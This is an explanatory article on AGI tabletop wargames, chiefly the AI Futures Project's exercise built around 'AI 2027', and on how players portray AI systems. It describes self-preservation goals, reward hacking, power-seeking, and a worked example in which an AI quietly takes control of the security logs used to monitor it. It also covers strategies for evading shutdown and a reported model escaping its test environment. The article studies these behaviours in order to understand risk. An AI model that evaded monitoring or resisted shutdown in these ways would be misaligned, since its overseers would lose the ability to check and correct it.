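# People playing AI systems in tabletop exercises about AGI

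## What the exercises are and who sits at the table

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion game in which people take the roles of decision-makers and play through a scenario in turns. Emergency planners use the format for rehearsal. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines it as an informal meeting where members of an emergency team talk through what each of them would do, usually with a facilitator's help. Several groups have built such exercises around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The players represent governments, AI companies and others who would have to respond. In some of these games, one or more participants also play the AI systems and decide those systems' goals and actions. The best-documented exercise is one that the AI Futures Project, a small American research nonprofit, has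 run alongside *AI 2027*, its month-by-month scenario of how AI might come to surpass people.

Unlike a forecaster, who says what is likely to happen and can be wrong, the players in a tabletop exercise produce one possible course of events. Another group, or the same group with different dice, would produce a different one. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledges that games cannot predict the future but defends them because they bring out trade-offs, let people examine how decisions get made, and help with unlikely events that would have grave consequences. Repeating a game does not turn its results into a measurement either. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* covers eight runs of exercises on crisis decision-making, with nearly 150 people in all, but the designers wanted to inform a discussion, not to produce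 replicable, quantifiable results. A tally of how AGI games end should be treated with the same caution.

The word "simulation", which organisers and players often use, can also mislead. In a computer simulation, a program works out each step from fixed rules and can repeat the run thousands of times with one number changed. In a tabletop exercise, each step depends on the players' judgement. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), an article on the older AI strategy game Intelligence Rising, illustrates this with a picture of people at a table scattered with cards and dice, rather than the supercomputer a reader might have imagined. Most tabletop exercises have no fixed menu of moves. Players describe what their characters do, which can be anything possible in real life, and the facilitator decides the result.

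### The AI Futures Project and its scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, directs the project. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists four colleagues: Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI capabilities; Thomas Larsen, who works on the goals and effects of AI agents; Romeo Dean, who covers AI chips; and Jonas Vollmer, who handles operations and helped run the exercises. The group says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

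AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, and a Chinese rival some months behind. The early systems raise the pace of algorithmic progress by half, and by January 2027 their successor can triple it. In the spring OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the best human engineers, faster and in many copies. Over the rest of the year the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing people at every task, which is roughly how the scenario defines superintelligence. Meanwhile signs accumulate that the systems do not have the goals OpenBrain tried to give them. The group finished the "race" ending first, then wrote a "slowdown" ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful way out. The Hungarian outlet Qubit found neither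 ending cheerful. Its article *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) sums them up as either humanity losing control of its machines altogether or a few executives and politicians ending up with more power than anyone has ever held.

*AI 2027* lists the exercises among its influences, and it now supplies their setting. When a session runs much as *AI 2027* does, that is weak evidence for the scenario, since the players began from its premises and many had probably read it. Before publication, AI Futures Project warned readers that any forecast so specific would inevitably be inaccurate.

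Three ideas from the scenario recur in almost every account of play. The first is misalignment. A misaligned AI has goals other than the ones its developers intended, though these need not be malicious. This can happen because developers train a very large neural network on examples and feedback instead of writing its goals in code. OpenAI, in a passage quoted in *AI 2027*, compares this process to training a dog.

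Developers write a model spec, a published document that describes how the AI should behave and whose instructions come first. OpenBrain's spec combines a few broad aims, such as helping the user and obeying the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. The company can train the AI on this document and observe its behavior, but it cannot inspect the network to check whether the AI has internalized the spec. AI Futures Project points out that an AI that has been honest in every test may be committed to honesty, may have learned honesty as a means to some other end, or may be honest only about the kinds of things testers can check. The tests so far would not distinguish between these possibilities.

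A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that whoever runs a particular copy of an AI gives it before it starts work. It is narrower than the spec, which comes from the developer and is meant to hold for every copy. Two copies of one AI can therefore work for opposite sides, which matters in a game where a government has stolen an AI and runs it against the company that built it.

### How a session runs

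The project's standard session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an undated event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance that was online in July 2026, gives a fuller public description of the format. Its sessions last three to four hours, with turns of about 30 minutes that each cover one to three months of simulated time. If turns filled the whole session, there would be six to eight of them, covering between six months and two years, but the briefing and the discussion afterwards would reduce that. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in a session led by someone from the AI 2027 team, describes much the same format in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, with a dozen people round a conference table and half-hour rounds that each stood for a few months.

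The Montréal organisers call their facilitator "Reality". This person plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Players can only say what their characters attempt, such as launching a cyberattack or negotiating a treaty. The result depends largely on the facilitator's sense of how AI research, diplomacy and war work. When the facilitator belongs to the team that wrote *AI 2027*, the rulings will probably lean towards that scenario's view of the world.

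The roles vary slightly between sessions. Montréal's list has the US government, a leading AI company (with its leadership and its safety team), China, the press and public, and "the AIs themselves". Adler sat across from people playing a US president and a chief of staff, and next to a man who represented the whole field of AI safety. It is easy to miss in the project's own publicity that someone plays the AI. On the funding site Manifund, AI Futures Project (2025) gives the US president, China and the leading chief executive as examples of roles, and a recruitment post, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, lists nearly the same three. One reader who replied to the post complained that the scenario's website contained "precious little mechanical information" about the game.

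Players are supposed to put realism ahead of winning. The project asks them to simulate their actor accurately, and the Montréal organisers want everyone to act as the real actor would, given its knowledge and incentives, so that the group produces the most plausible future it can. This is demanding even for someone playing a president or a chief executive, who has real people to go by. Someone playing an AI has to be realistic about a system that does not yet exist. In Adler's session, a dice roll determined which values his character started with, and he decided the rest.

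### Where the game begins

The version on the project's site starts in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder. China is close behind and has stolen the AI's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the AI, so China now has a working copy. Research is speeding up on both sides.

The organisers chose this moment because, in their view, it is the last one in the scenario that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. AI Futures Project gives three reasons:

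- Governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone has automated the work of a research engineer.
- No AI company is likely to have security good enough to stop China in the near future.
- The race towards AGI appears to be tightening.

After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, and extrapolation gives little guidance on what a frightened government does, so the players take over at that point. *AI 2027* itself is more cautious about the date. It describes its forecast as substantially better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, so the exercise starts a few months into the less well-grounded part of the forecast.

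The choice also limits what a session can be evidence for. The superhuman coder, the theft and the narrow lead are all part of the starting scenario, so playing it out cannot show whether they are likely. At most it can show what the players think would follow.

Newer sessions start later. The Montréal game opens in January 2028, when a leading US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts in a widening range of other work. The listing doesn't mention stolen weights or explain the new date, though the change fits the project's own view of timing. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the authors wrote that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

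In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was an attempt at prediction. The project describes a plan in which the United States and China coordinate to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leading ones. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set self-interest aside. In a tabletop exercise, players can argue in character about whether leaders would behave that way.

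The team has also looked for a developer to build an online version in which language models would play the characters that no human has taken. It eventually aims to reach millions of players with it. On Manifund, Vollmer also listed a boxed board game as a possibility.

### How many sessions, and who came

Counts of the sessions differ. The credits on the *About Us* page mention "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people as background to *AI 2027*, while further down the same page the organisers put their total at over 30. The introduction to *AI 2027* gives approximately 25. The project's Manifund page gives about 30 in one passage and about 35 in another, probably because someone updated only one of them. The counts may not conflict, since the two lower ones cover exercises that fed into the scenario and the others cover everything the team had run by the time of writing.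 Twenty-five sessions of 8 to 14 people make between 200 and 350 seats, which is consistent with "hundreds" if few people came twice. None of the figures comes with a list of dates, players or results. The Manifund text dates from 2025, so the total is presumably higher by now.

Past participants include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with congressional staffers and journalists. In spring 2025 the project planned several sessions in Washington for senior officials and hoped, if those went well, to reach hundreds of people there within the year. It told prospective donors that demand had spread solely by word of mouth from satisfied participants, two of whom said the exercise had led them to change careers. Players recruited this way probably take fast AI progress more seriously than most officials or executives do, and they bring that attitude to the characters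 they play.

Anyone can ask the project for help with running the exercise, and some groups have organised their own. In Munich, a host who goes by Parzival announced two sessions on the events site Meetup and billed the later one as the second of its kind in Europe. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival asked people to spend at least ten minutes on the scenario's website beforehand and planned ten minutes of play for each month from May 2027 onward. The suggested roles included Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and *The New York Times*, as well as two AI roles: "o5", apparently a future model in OpenAI's "o" series, and a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem". The second AI role is unusual because one player represents a whole population of separate AI programs with no single owner. A session in Montréal was to take place at Omega Labs, a community space, and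 the listing showed three people going. Both hosts' announcements describe how they meant to play but don't report how the games went.

Outsiders can learn about play from four kinds of text. The organisers' statements cover the most sessions, but they are very short and come from people with a stake in the exercise. People who played the AI, such as Adler, can report what they were trying to do and why, but usually for only one afternoon. Other players can describe only how the AI's moves looked to them. Studies of comparable games are more systematic, but nobody plays the AI in those games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of Intelligence Rising, and RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which reports on 26 games, went through peer review.

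## How the AI role is set up

Players describe the same basic setup, in which a random draw determines the AI's goals, the scenario determines its capabilities, and the player decides what it does. Much of the rest depends on the facilitator.

### Drawing the goals

The AI player begins by finding out what the character wants. Adler rolled dice to decide this, while the player in another session drew from a set of possible goals, each with its own probability, that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two.

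The draw is random because nobody knows what goals the first powerful AIs will have. Adler writes that he, the AI 2027 team and many other AI researchers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The first powerful ones might share human values by luck, or they might pursue something else. Even someone certain of misalignment would struggle to say which wrong goal to give the character. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that any specific guess about an AI's exact goal is unlikely to be right, and recalled that the team had given one possibility perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. On those numbers, an exercise that gave every AI player the same goal would have at least an 80% chance of using the wrong one.

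Players have described several of the goals that came up:

- Adler's character wasn't evil, but if it had to choose between preserving itself and doing right by humanity, it would preserve itself.
- At The Curve, a conference in November 2024 where two groups played an earlier version set in 2026, one group's AIs got "true morality". Zvi Mowshowitz, who played in that group, describes this in *AI #92*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. He compares it to "CEV", short for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought things through.
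- Another group started with AIs that followed their spec but were also given to myopic reward hacking, which means getting a high score on the task at hand by means the developers didn't intend.
- In a game built around an unusually competent Chinese government, the AI was very power-seeking but kept within certain ethical limits. It also wanted, to some extent, to follow its spec.

These instructions vary widely in how much they leave the player to decide. Adler's is a rule about priorities, so it only applies when survival and human welfare conflict. He still had to decide what counted as a threat to survival, including whether an AI would regard being retrained as one. "True morality" requires far more judgment, because the player has to work out what is right, and two conscientious people could play the same draw in opposite ways. Ethical limits on a hunger for power raise a similar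 problem. Someone has to decide, usually in a few minutes, whether flattering a president who controls the data centres breaks those limits.

The player who reported the reward-hacking mix called it optimistic and thought the game was unrealistic. An AI whose only goal is a good score on its current task has little reason to make a long-term plan to take power, so the mix removes much of the danger the exercise is meant to explore.

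The closest public counterpart to the goal draw is AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario that sorts the goals an AI called Agent-3 might end up with. The AI might adopt the goals written in its model spec or system prompt. It might instead adopt the goals its developers intended, which can differ if the written version has consequences they didn't foresee. It might also pick up a distorted version of either, so that it is aligned in some ways and not in others. Because training rewards the AI for scoring well, it could come to want the reward itself, or something that tended to go along with reward. This last group includes goals that are useful for almost any other goal, such as survival, since an AI that has been switched off can't pursue anything.

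Most goals from actual games fit on this list. Adler's goal resembles the useful-for-anything kind, and the reward hacker combines written instructions with a desire for reward. "True morality" is harder to place, because what an AI does when it acts rightly may not match anything its developers wrote or meant. The project hasn't said it uses the forecast as the table for the game, though the same people wrote both.

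Dice determined the values Adler's character would "start with", and Mowshowitz likewise refers to an initial alignment roll. Both phrasings leave room for the goals to change during the game, since the company may retrain its AI or use it to build a successor, which could have different goals. A facilitator could roll again at that point or let the old goals carry over. Rolling again would make building a successor risky for the AI as well as for the humans.

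### Raising the AI's abilities

The AI player's own ability isn't supposed to limit what the character can do. In Adler's session, AI progress followed the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. His character became more capable each round, including at training still more powerful systems. Adler acknowledged that a real superintelligence's plans would probably all have been better than his.

The schedule partly solves this problem. A player can't invent a new way to break into a rival's computers during a game, but can say that the AI tries to break in. The facilitator can then judge the attempt by what an AI at that stage could plausibly do. This works better for skill than for strategy, since the AI attempts only what its player thinks of. Readers have suggested ways to bring more thinking to the role. One reader of *AI #92* called it a missed opportunity not to have real AIs play the AIs. In a discussion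 of another game, someone proposed having an online audience play the AI together, because a crowd could think through far more than the few people playing the humans.

The person playing the AI has little time to get used to the role. The game about China began roughly nine months before superintelligence. Those nine months would take three to nine turns at the Montréal format's pace of one to three months a turn. The character could go from the level of a very good engineer to beyond any human within an afternoon.

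A schedule for overall AI progress doesn't specify the order in which abilities arrive. Mowshowitz found that this order had a big effect on how games went, and that the timing of superhuman persuasion mattered especially. An AI that can persuade before it can hack will work through the president's advisers, but it may not need them if it can hack first.

People at the conference disagreed about whether superhuman persuasion is possible. Some argued to Mowshowitz that the best human persuaders are already close to the limit. He thinks this is absurd. He argues that an AI could start by imitating those persuaders, then read every signal the listener gives, think for as long as it needs and rehearse the conversation with simulated people. He accepts that it is fair to ask when in AI development this ability would appear. One of his readers liked the idea of building dice rolls into the game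 to choose among the plausible options, so that the order of abilities would be handled much as goals already are.

Players can also disrupt the schedule for AI progress. In the China game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and removed much of the world's computing power. Forecasts of AI progress assume a certain supply of chips, so after an event like that the facilitator has to decide how much progress slows. The facilitator has to make the same decision when research is paused.

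Some designers would tie the AI's growth to the other players' decisions instead of a timetable. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a 2026 essay by a game designer, proposes that the AI players begin almost as spectators. Each new model a company builds would earn it money but might be dangerous, and as better models came into use, the AI players would gain powers such as launching cyberattacks or controlling military units. Past a certain tier, they would be nearly unstoppable. The designer had just tried *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 people, in which three players formed a faction called "The AI". Some playtesters weren't sure whether the three represented a superintelligence or criminals using an AI with its safeguards removed. The AI Futures exercise avoids that confusion by giving its AI a developer, a starting level and a set of goals.

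### What the other players know

Players who have read *AI 2027* know roughly how capable the AI should be in a given month, but they may not know its goals. In one session, the other players didn't know that the American AI was aligned. They had to guess from its behaviour, and some guessed wrong.

This puts the players running the AI company in something like the position of a real developer. They can watch the AI, question it and order tests. Somebody has to decide what the tests find, and that depends on the AI's goals, which the testers can't see. For example, a test for sabotage won't expose an AI whose goals give it no reason to sabotage anything. The facilitator therefore needs to know both the AI's goals and what each test would detect.

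*The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced a roleplaying game in which the players jointly control one misaligned AI in the modern world, and the game master plays the humans who oppose it. The players all know from the start that the AI is misaligned, and they spend their time scheming. In the AI Futures exercise, by contrast, the players in human roles have to decide how far to trust an AI that may deserve their trust.

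The megagame proposal would probably also keep the AI's real abilities at any moment private, because much of the fear of a hostile superintelligence comes from the chance that it could sneak up on people. Even a company that had a good idea of its system's goals would then have to worry that the system was deliberately underperforming.

### Ruling on what the AI attempts

The facilitator rules on the AI's contested actions the same way as on anyone else's, and dice can also decide rivalries between human characters. At The Curve, Mowshowitz was playing Sam Altman, who lost a struggle for control of the combined American AI project on a single die roll. Mowshowitz then played Elon Musk.

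Rulings on an advanced AI's actions are harder to base on precedent. A facilitator judging a naval blockade can draw on earlier blockades, but nobody has watched a superhuman AI try to win over a cabinet. The facilitator has to estimate what such a system could do, remember what precautions the other players took, and set odds while a dozen people wait.

One frustrated participant in an AI Futures session, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wished the simulation could respond accurately to people's creative strategies. The player felt it was limited because the game master only had time to make quick, ad hoc calls. They thought they had perhaps learned about as much from another game of an hour and a half as from a session of more than six hours. So extra hours may not help much if one person still has to judge every action quickly.

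The essay criticizes *The Endgame* because only the game master's discretion limited what a faction could do in a turn. A company could release a new model just by saying it had. The designer wants players to spend resources such as computing power, talent and money on their actions. This would also limit an AI player, since even a brilliant system needs chips to run on. In the China game, people tracked roughly what share of the world's computing power each group of AIs had. This gave the facilitator a firmer basis than intuition, at least for judging how much an AI could do at once.

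### One player, many systems

"The AI" in these games is rarely a single machine. The leading company runs many copies, and China has one that it stole. One way to handle this is to add players. A story from one session mentions "the western AGI player", which implies that someone else played an AI on another side. Parzival's Munich game also had two AI roles.

A second AI player lets the AIs bargain with each other. It also raises the question of whether the two should share a draw. China's copy has the same weights as the American original, so if goals come from the weights, the two should have the same goals at the moment of the theft. Further training could make their goals differ. A facilitator who gives each player a separate draw is in effect assuming that this has already happened, or that the Chinese system is a different AI altogether.

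One person can also play several AIs. In the China game, the AI player often had copies with different system prompts come into conflict. The player then has to argue both sides of a dispute with a single set of underlying goals.

The same group used OpenAI's current model spec as a reference. To the extent that the AI wanted to follow its spec, it put principles such as human rights above obedience to its system prompt. So if the company's chief executive ordered the AI to help purge rivals, the player could check whether the order violated one of those principles, and obey if it didn't.

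That ordering mattered when a power struggle broke out at an American AI company. The AI would obey whoever wrote the system prompt, as long as the instructions didn't conflict with its basic principles. The dispute therefore depended partly on who physically controlled the computers, when it might otherwise have depended on the company's legal structure.

OpenAI wrote the spec for AI systems in ordinary use, so a player in a simulated coup has to extend it to fit. People can also rewrite the spec during a game, which gives an AI that obeys it a reason to influence them. A player can therefore follow the spec faithfully while trying to change it.

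### How many AIs a game needs

After one of the China game's players published notes on it, a reader objected to the small number of AIs. The reader expected most of a future AI's goals to come from its system prompt and scaffolding (the software built around a model), as they do today, with the spec mainly setting limits on those goals. If so, one set of weights running under a thousand prompts amounts to a thousand AIs, equally intelligent but with different aims. The reader expected thousands or millions of such AIs, thought that representing them with one to four greatly reduced that number, and wanted to see a more decentralised game.

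Someone familiar with the session replied that it had been about as decentralised as the reader expected, because its world contained thousands or millions of AI factions, though they weren't equally powerful. All the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, perhaps with a few variants meant to work together towards the company's goals. OpenAI's AIs made up 20% of the world's AIs at first, and a little over 50% at one point. The five largest factions held something like 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The person concluded that, to a first approximation, one could treat this as a world of one to four AI factions, plus many minor ones that could cause trouble or shout warnings but had no significant power.

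A common way to count groups of unequal size gives a rough check on that approximation. It squares each group's share, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total. Ten equal groups count as ten, while one very large group and nine tiny ones count as little more than one. Suppose the largest five factions hold 90% between them and the remaining 10% is split among so many others that its squares hardly matter. If one of the five holds 20%, the count can't exceed about six. If one holds 50%, it can't exceed about three and a half. The reply's "one to four" therefore fits the later part of the game better than the beginning, when up to six factions may have mattered.

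The reply deals well with the number of AIs. A million chatbots with a million different prompts won't shape events if they have little computing power and no one important listens to them. The reply also accepts the reader's main premise, that prompts can create separate factions, but argues that the biggest operator would give nearly all its AIs the same prompt.

Counting factions by prompt doesn't settle whether AIs under the same prompt act as one. A company might have one group of copies designing chips and another checking the first group's work, and over months of separate tasks the groups could develop different goals. If the draw puts a goal in the weights, counting by prompt would instead give too many factions, because AIs with different prompts may secretly share that goal and cooperate across companies. The number of AIs a game needs depends on where their goals come from, which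 nobody at the table can check.

The percentages also apply to only one imagined world, because they follow from assumptions about who owns the data centres. Ownership can change quickly, as the missile strikes in that game show. If computing power were spread more evenly at the start, a group would need more AI players or would have to accept a cruder simulation.

Another reply claimed only that the game had tried to model the public's AIs. In one phase, the company with the leading AI kept it to itself, and that system had nearly half the world's computing power and was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, the public could use frontier AIs too. These AIs didn't change the outcome much, but the player who wrote the reply thought they could have if a pause had happened. Small factions might matter more once the large ones have stopped, and a game that represents only the top few would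 miss that. The player also acknowledged that nobody can list millions of goals.

### A turn, worked through

The following turn, invented for illustration, covers July and August 2027. The AI player has drawn two goals: follow the model spec, and gain as much influence as the spec allows. Another person plays China's copy, which has instructions in its system prompt to serve the Chinese government's AI programme.

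The facilitator starts with an update on what the AI can do. The American AI is now a better researcher than anyone at the company and writes as well as a first-rate speechwriter, but it can't yet talk an alert expert into doing something foolish. The players then announce what they will try. The company's safety lead tests the AI for lying and sabotage, the US president wants to know whether the system is safe, and the Chinese AI tries to break into the American company's network.

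The American AI's player tells the facilitator in a note that the AI will take the tests honestly and offer the president's staff a daily briefing on AI. The AI will also offer to manage the company's security logs, citing the threat from China.

The AI passes the tests by behaving honestly, so the facilitator doesn't roll for them. The briefing doesn't need a ruling either, because the person playing the president accepts it. The facilitator does roll for the logs. Two turns ago the safety lead said that a person would review them every week, so she might object to the AI managing records she uses to monitor it. The facilitator reckons she is busy and gives her a one-in-three chance of stepping in, on a roll of 1 or 2. The die shows 5, so she doesn't. The facilitator rolls separately for the Chinese attack, which fails, then tells the table that the AI passed its tests and the company fought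 off an intrusion. This sounds like good news to the other players, but the AI now has a daily channel to the president and controls the evidence of its own conduct.

Chance decided one of these steps, but the facilitator chose the odds. If the AI takes a one-in-three risk of being noticed in each of six turns, it gets through all six about 9% of the time (two thirds to the sixth power). If the facilitator had given the safety lead a one-in-six chance of noticing it, the AI would get through about 33% of the time, almost four times as often. Nobody has ever seen such a system, so it would be hard to argue at the table that one in three is right and one in six is wrong.

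### Unpublished rules

The full rules and goal distribution of the AI Futures exercise do not appear to be public. AI Futures Project's public description includes no table of goals and no rules for handling the AI's actions.

The reader who complained about missing mechanics under *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* also asked whether a write-up existed. In 2026, a commenter on the megagame essay assumed that the rules were ready to publish and asked Kokotajlo how they compared with *The Endgame*. Some groups put together their own versions, so two sessions called the AI 2027 exercise may use different tables of goals.

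The missing distribution makes it hard to interpret any count of how games end. Suppose an aligned AI always leads to a good ending and a misaligned one to a bad ending. If half the possible draws were aligned, about half the games would end well, but only because the organisers had set those odds. If one in ten were aligned, about one game in ten would end well, even with the same players making the same choices. Real games may not follow the draw so closely, but without the probabilities an outsider can't tell how much the players affected the results.

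The planned online version may require the team to write more of this down. Without a human facilitator, the software would need instructions for choosing goals, raising the AI's abilities and deciding what its actions achieve. The team could still hide those instructions from the players.

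## What the organisers say happened

AI Futures Project has published one short paragraph on how its games end. It reports that most finish with the development of superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and let power pass to the leading company. Every game includes cyberattacks, Taiwan sometimes faces an invasion, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

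Only the claim about cyberattacks can be converted to a number. In 30 games, "most" could mean 16 or 29, and "sometimes" could mean 3 or 20. The "few" world wars might be 3 (10% of the games) or 5 (17%).

Several of these results follow largely from the setup. When play begins, China has just stolen the American company's AI and both sides can run a superhuman coder, so a game without cyberattacks would be surprising. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so both sides have a reason to fight over it. Superintelligence is also close from the first turn because research is already speeding up, and someone will probably build it within the session unless something prevents it. The minority of games that ended differently would be more informative, but the organisers give no details of them. Players may have agreed to a pause, fought a war that wrecked the data centres or run out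 of time. Elsewhere the organisers have mentioned AIs that declined to improve themselves.

The statement about alignment may mostly reflect which goals were drawn. The organisers haven't said how often retraining changed an AI's goals later in a game.

They also haven't broken down the endings by the AI's goals, so the totals don't show whether those goals affected who ended up in charge. Suppose the AI was aligned in 15 games and misaligned in 15, and that AIs ended up in charge in 12 of the 30. If all 12 were games with a misaligned AI, the AI's goals would seem to have decided the outcome. If six had an aligned AI and six a misaligned one, people would seem to have handed over power regardless of the AI's goals.

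### One person taking over the world

The poker champion Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov hosted Kokotajlo on The Win-Win Podcast for *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, released on 3 April 2025. The show advertised the episode as explaining why so many of these games "end with one person taking over the world". This wording comes from the show's publicity, not from a quotation by Kokotajlo, and it gives no count. The same sentence also refers to simulations that militaries use, so it may not describe only his own games.

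Twelve days later, Kokotajlo spoke about control on a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, published as *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). He said the scenario's two endings turn out very well or very badly for most people "depending on who controls the AI basically". In the race ending, nobody controls the AIs, which have goals their owners never wanted. This becomes obvious only after people have put them in charge of everything. In the slowdown ending, the company works out how to give its AIs the goals it chooses. An oversight committee of chief executives and government figures, including the president, chooses those goals and therefore holds the power.

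The race ending is an AI takeover. In the slowdown ending, a small group of people holds decisive power instead, and they can hold it only because their AIs obey them. Progress on alignment therefore makes an AI takeover less likely but makes it easier for a person to seize power. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo gave the risk of a power grab as one example of what readers might take from the scenario. Even if AIs proved easy to control, somebody would have to control them, and under present arrangements he expected that to be someone like a chief executive.

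In a game, a takeover by one person and a takeover by an AI can look identical to most players. A misaligned AI might help a president defeat every rival because it expects to control the president afterwards. The person playing the president thinks they have won, and only the AI player and the facilitator know otherwise. If the session stops there, one observer could record a takeover by the president and another a takeover by the AI. Anyone counting outcomes would need to know the AI's hidden goals and decide how far beyond the last turn to project events.

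The casting may also make it too easy for one person to take over. A real president depends on officials, courts and generals who can refuse an order. In a tabletop exercise, the only one of these people played by a participant may be a chief of staff, and the rest appear only when the facilitator remembers to include them. Advanced AI might weaken the same checks in a real government, since a leader whose AIs can do the work of the civil service and the army needs far fewer people to cooperate. The games could be exaggerating a real danger, and nothing the organisers have published helps to show by how much.

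Kokotajlo returned to the subject in September 2025, in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs, for a total of 1 to 15 distinct AIs. He spoke of "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He said nobody currently decides what those minds value, because nobody has solved alignment. If that changed, he said, the people who set the values would rule through the AIs, and otherwise the AIs themselves would rule.

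By July 2026 he was treating concentration of power and loss of control as separate problems. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists five dangers of superintelligence in rising order of his concern, with concentration of power fourth and loss of control last. So even if many of his games end with one person in charge, he fears loss of control more. He thinks it is more likely than not if the current race continues. He doesn't seem to base his probabilities on the games. One piece of evidence he gives for loss of control is a real event, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

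### From the games to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team ran the exercise "basically for ourselves to give us ideas for how to write the story". He had thought of it as a sideshow until its popularity surprised him.

Lifland said in the same conversation that people who had worked in government played the US government and technical experts often played the AIs. This was meant to let the writers see how someone with inside knowledge reacted when, for example, a rival stole the company's best system. A technical expert has a detailed idea of how training can go wrong, which most people lack. The expert may also arrive already convinced that it will go wrong, and would probably play a misaligned AI more skilfully than an aligned one.

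The team began writing in January 2024 and also drew on sources other than the games. More than a hundred people commented on at least one draft. The writers held whiteboard sessions with experts on particular parts of the story, and when they were unsure how relations between the United States and China should go in the slowdown ending, they sent a document to people who knew the field. The team hasn't said which passages came from which source, so it is hard to judge how much of *AI 2027* would be different without the games.

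The games covered a wider range of endings than the published story, which has only two because the team didn't have time to write more. The team picked the endings it found most plausible or most useful. Both include a deal between the United States and China, though Kokotajlo said the story could very easily have gone to war instead, as a few of the games did.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also ran a different kind of session, which is easy to confuse with the tabletop exercise but had no roles or opponents. People spent a couple of hours writing down how they expected the next few decades of AI to go. Several had assumed a long gap, perhaps 15 years, between the advances they expected soon and superintelligence. After listing those advances, they decided the gap made no sense and shortened their forecasts. The forecasters who ran the session expect fast progress themselves, and their account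 doesn't show whether the new forecasts were better.

### Moves that nobody made

An exchange on the forum LessWrong gives some idea of what didn't happen in the games. It concerned Agent-4, the misaligned AI that has taken over much of OpenBrain's research by the later part of *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, people at the company find evidence against Agent-4, and the company locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. A reader asked why Agent-4 lets this happen. It helps defend the company's network, so it could probably see the investigation coming.

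One of the scenario's authors had considered this objection before and had a few answers:

- Agent-4 might be superb at AI research and much worse at corporate politics.
- The committee might make its decision out of Agent-4's sight and act before it found out.
- An earlier attempt to escape would have been extremely risky.
- If Agent-4 was good enough at persuasion to get its way, events would follow the race ending, so the objection could simply mean that the slowdown ending is less likely.

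The reader wasn't satisfied, because doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4 and it would be hard to plan the lock without the system that handles security knowing. The reader suggested that Agent-4 could have prepared for being shut down, let a competitor get a copy of it or its secrets, or influenced the human politics around the decision.

The author replied that none of this had happened in the team's wargames and that the players might have lacked imagination. The author found the strategies plausible but wasn't sure they were low-risk, and called the objection the best the team had received so far.

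This answer is unusually frank. The absence of these moves proves little, because the players may have considered them and judged them too dangerous, or may never have thought of them. A record of how the games ended doesn't show which, and a written scenario that draws on the games can have the same gap. The third kind of move did appear later, at least in broad outline, when the AIs in the China game described earlier used conflicts between the humans to advance their own goals.

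### What thirty games can rule out

Some simple arithmetic shows how much an absence could prove even under ideal conditions. Suppose an outcome has the same probability p in every game, and the games are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on any other. The chance that the outcome never occurs in n games is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with never seeing it, set that expression equal to 5% and solve for p:

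p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 games, this gives 9.5%, so an outcome with that true rate would be missing from all 30 games about 5% of the time. Rarer outcomes would be missed more often, about 21% of the time at a true rate of 5% and about 55% at 2%. If a takeover by some unusual route had a 2% chance of happening in each game, the organisers could easily have run the whole series without seeing it.

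By the same calculation, cyberattacks in 30 out of 30 games are compatible with a true rate as low as 90.5%.

For Agent-4's unused strategies, 30 is too generous a number. An AI that shares its developers' goals has little reason to prepare for being caught, and a misaligned one needs such plans mainly when people start to suspect it. Nobody outside the team knows how many games reached that point. The bound rises quickly as the number falls:

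| Games in which the move could have come up | Highest true rate compatible with never seeing it |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |

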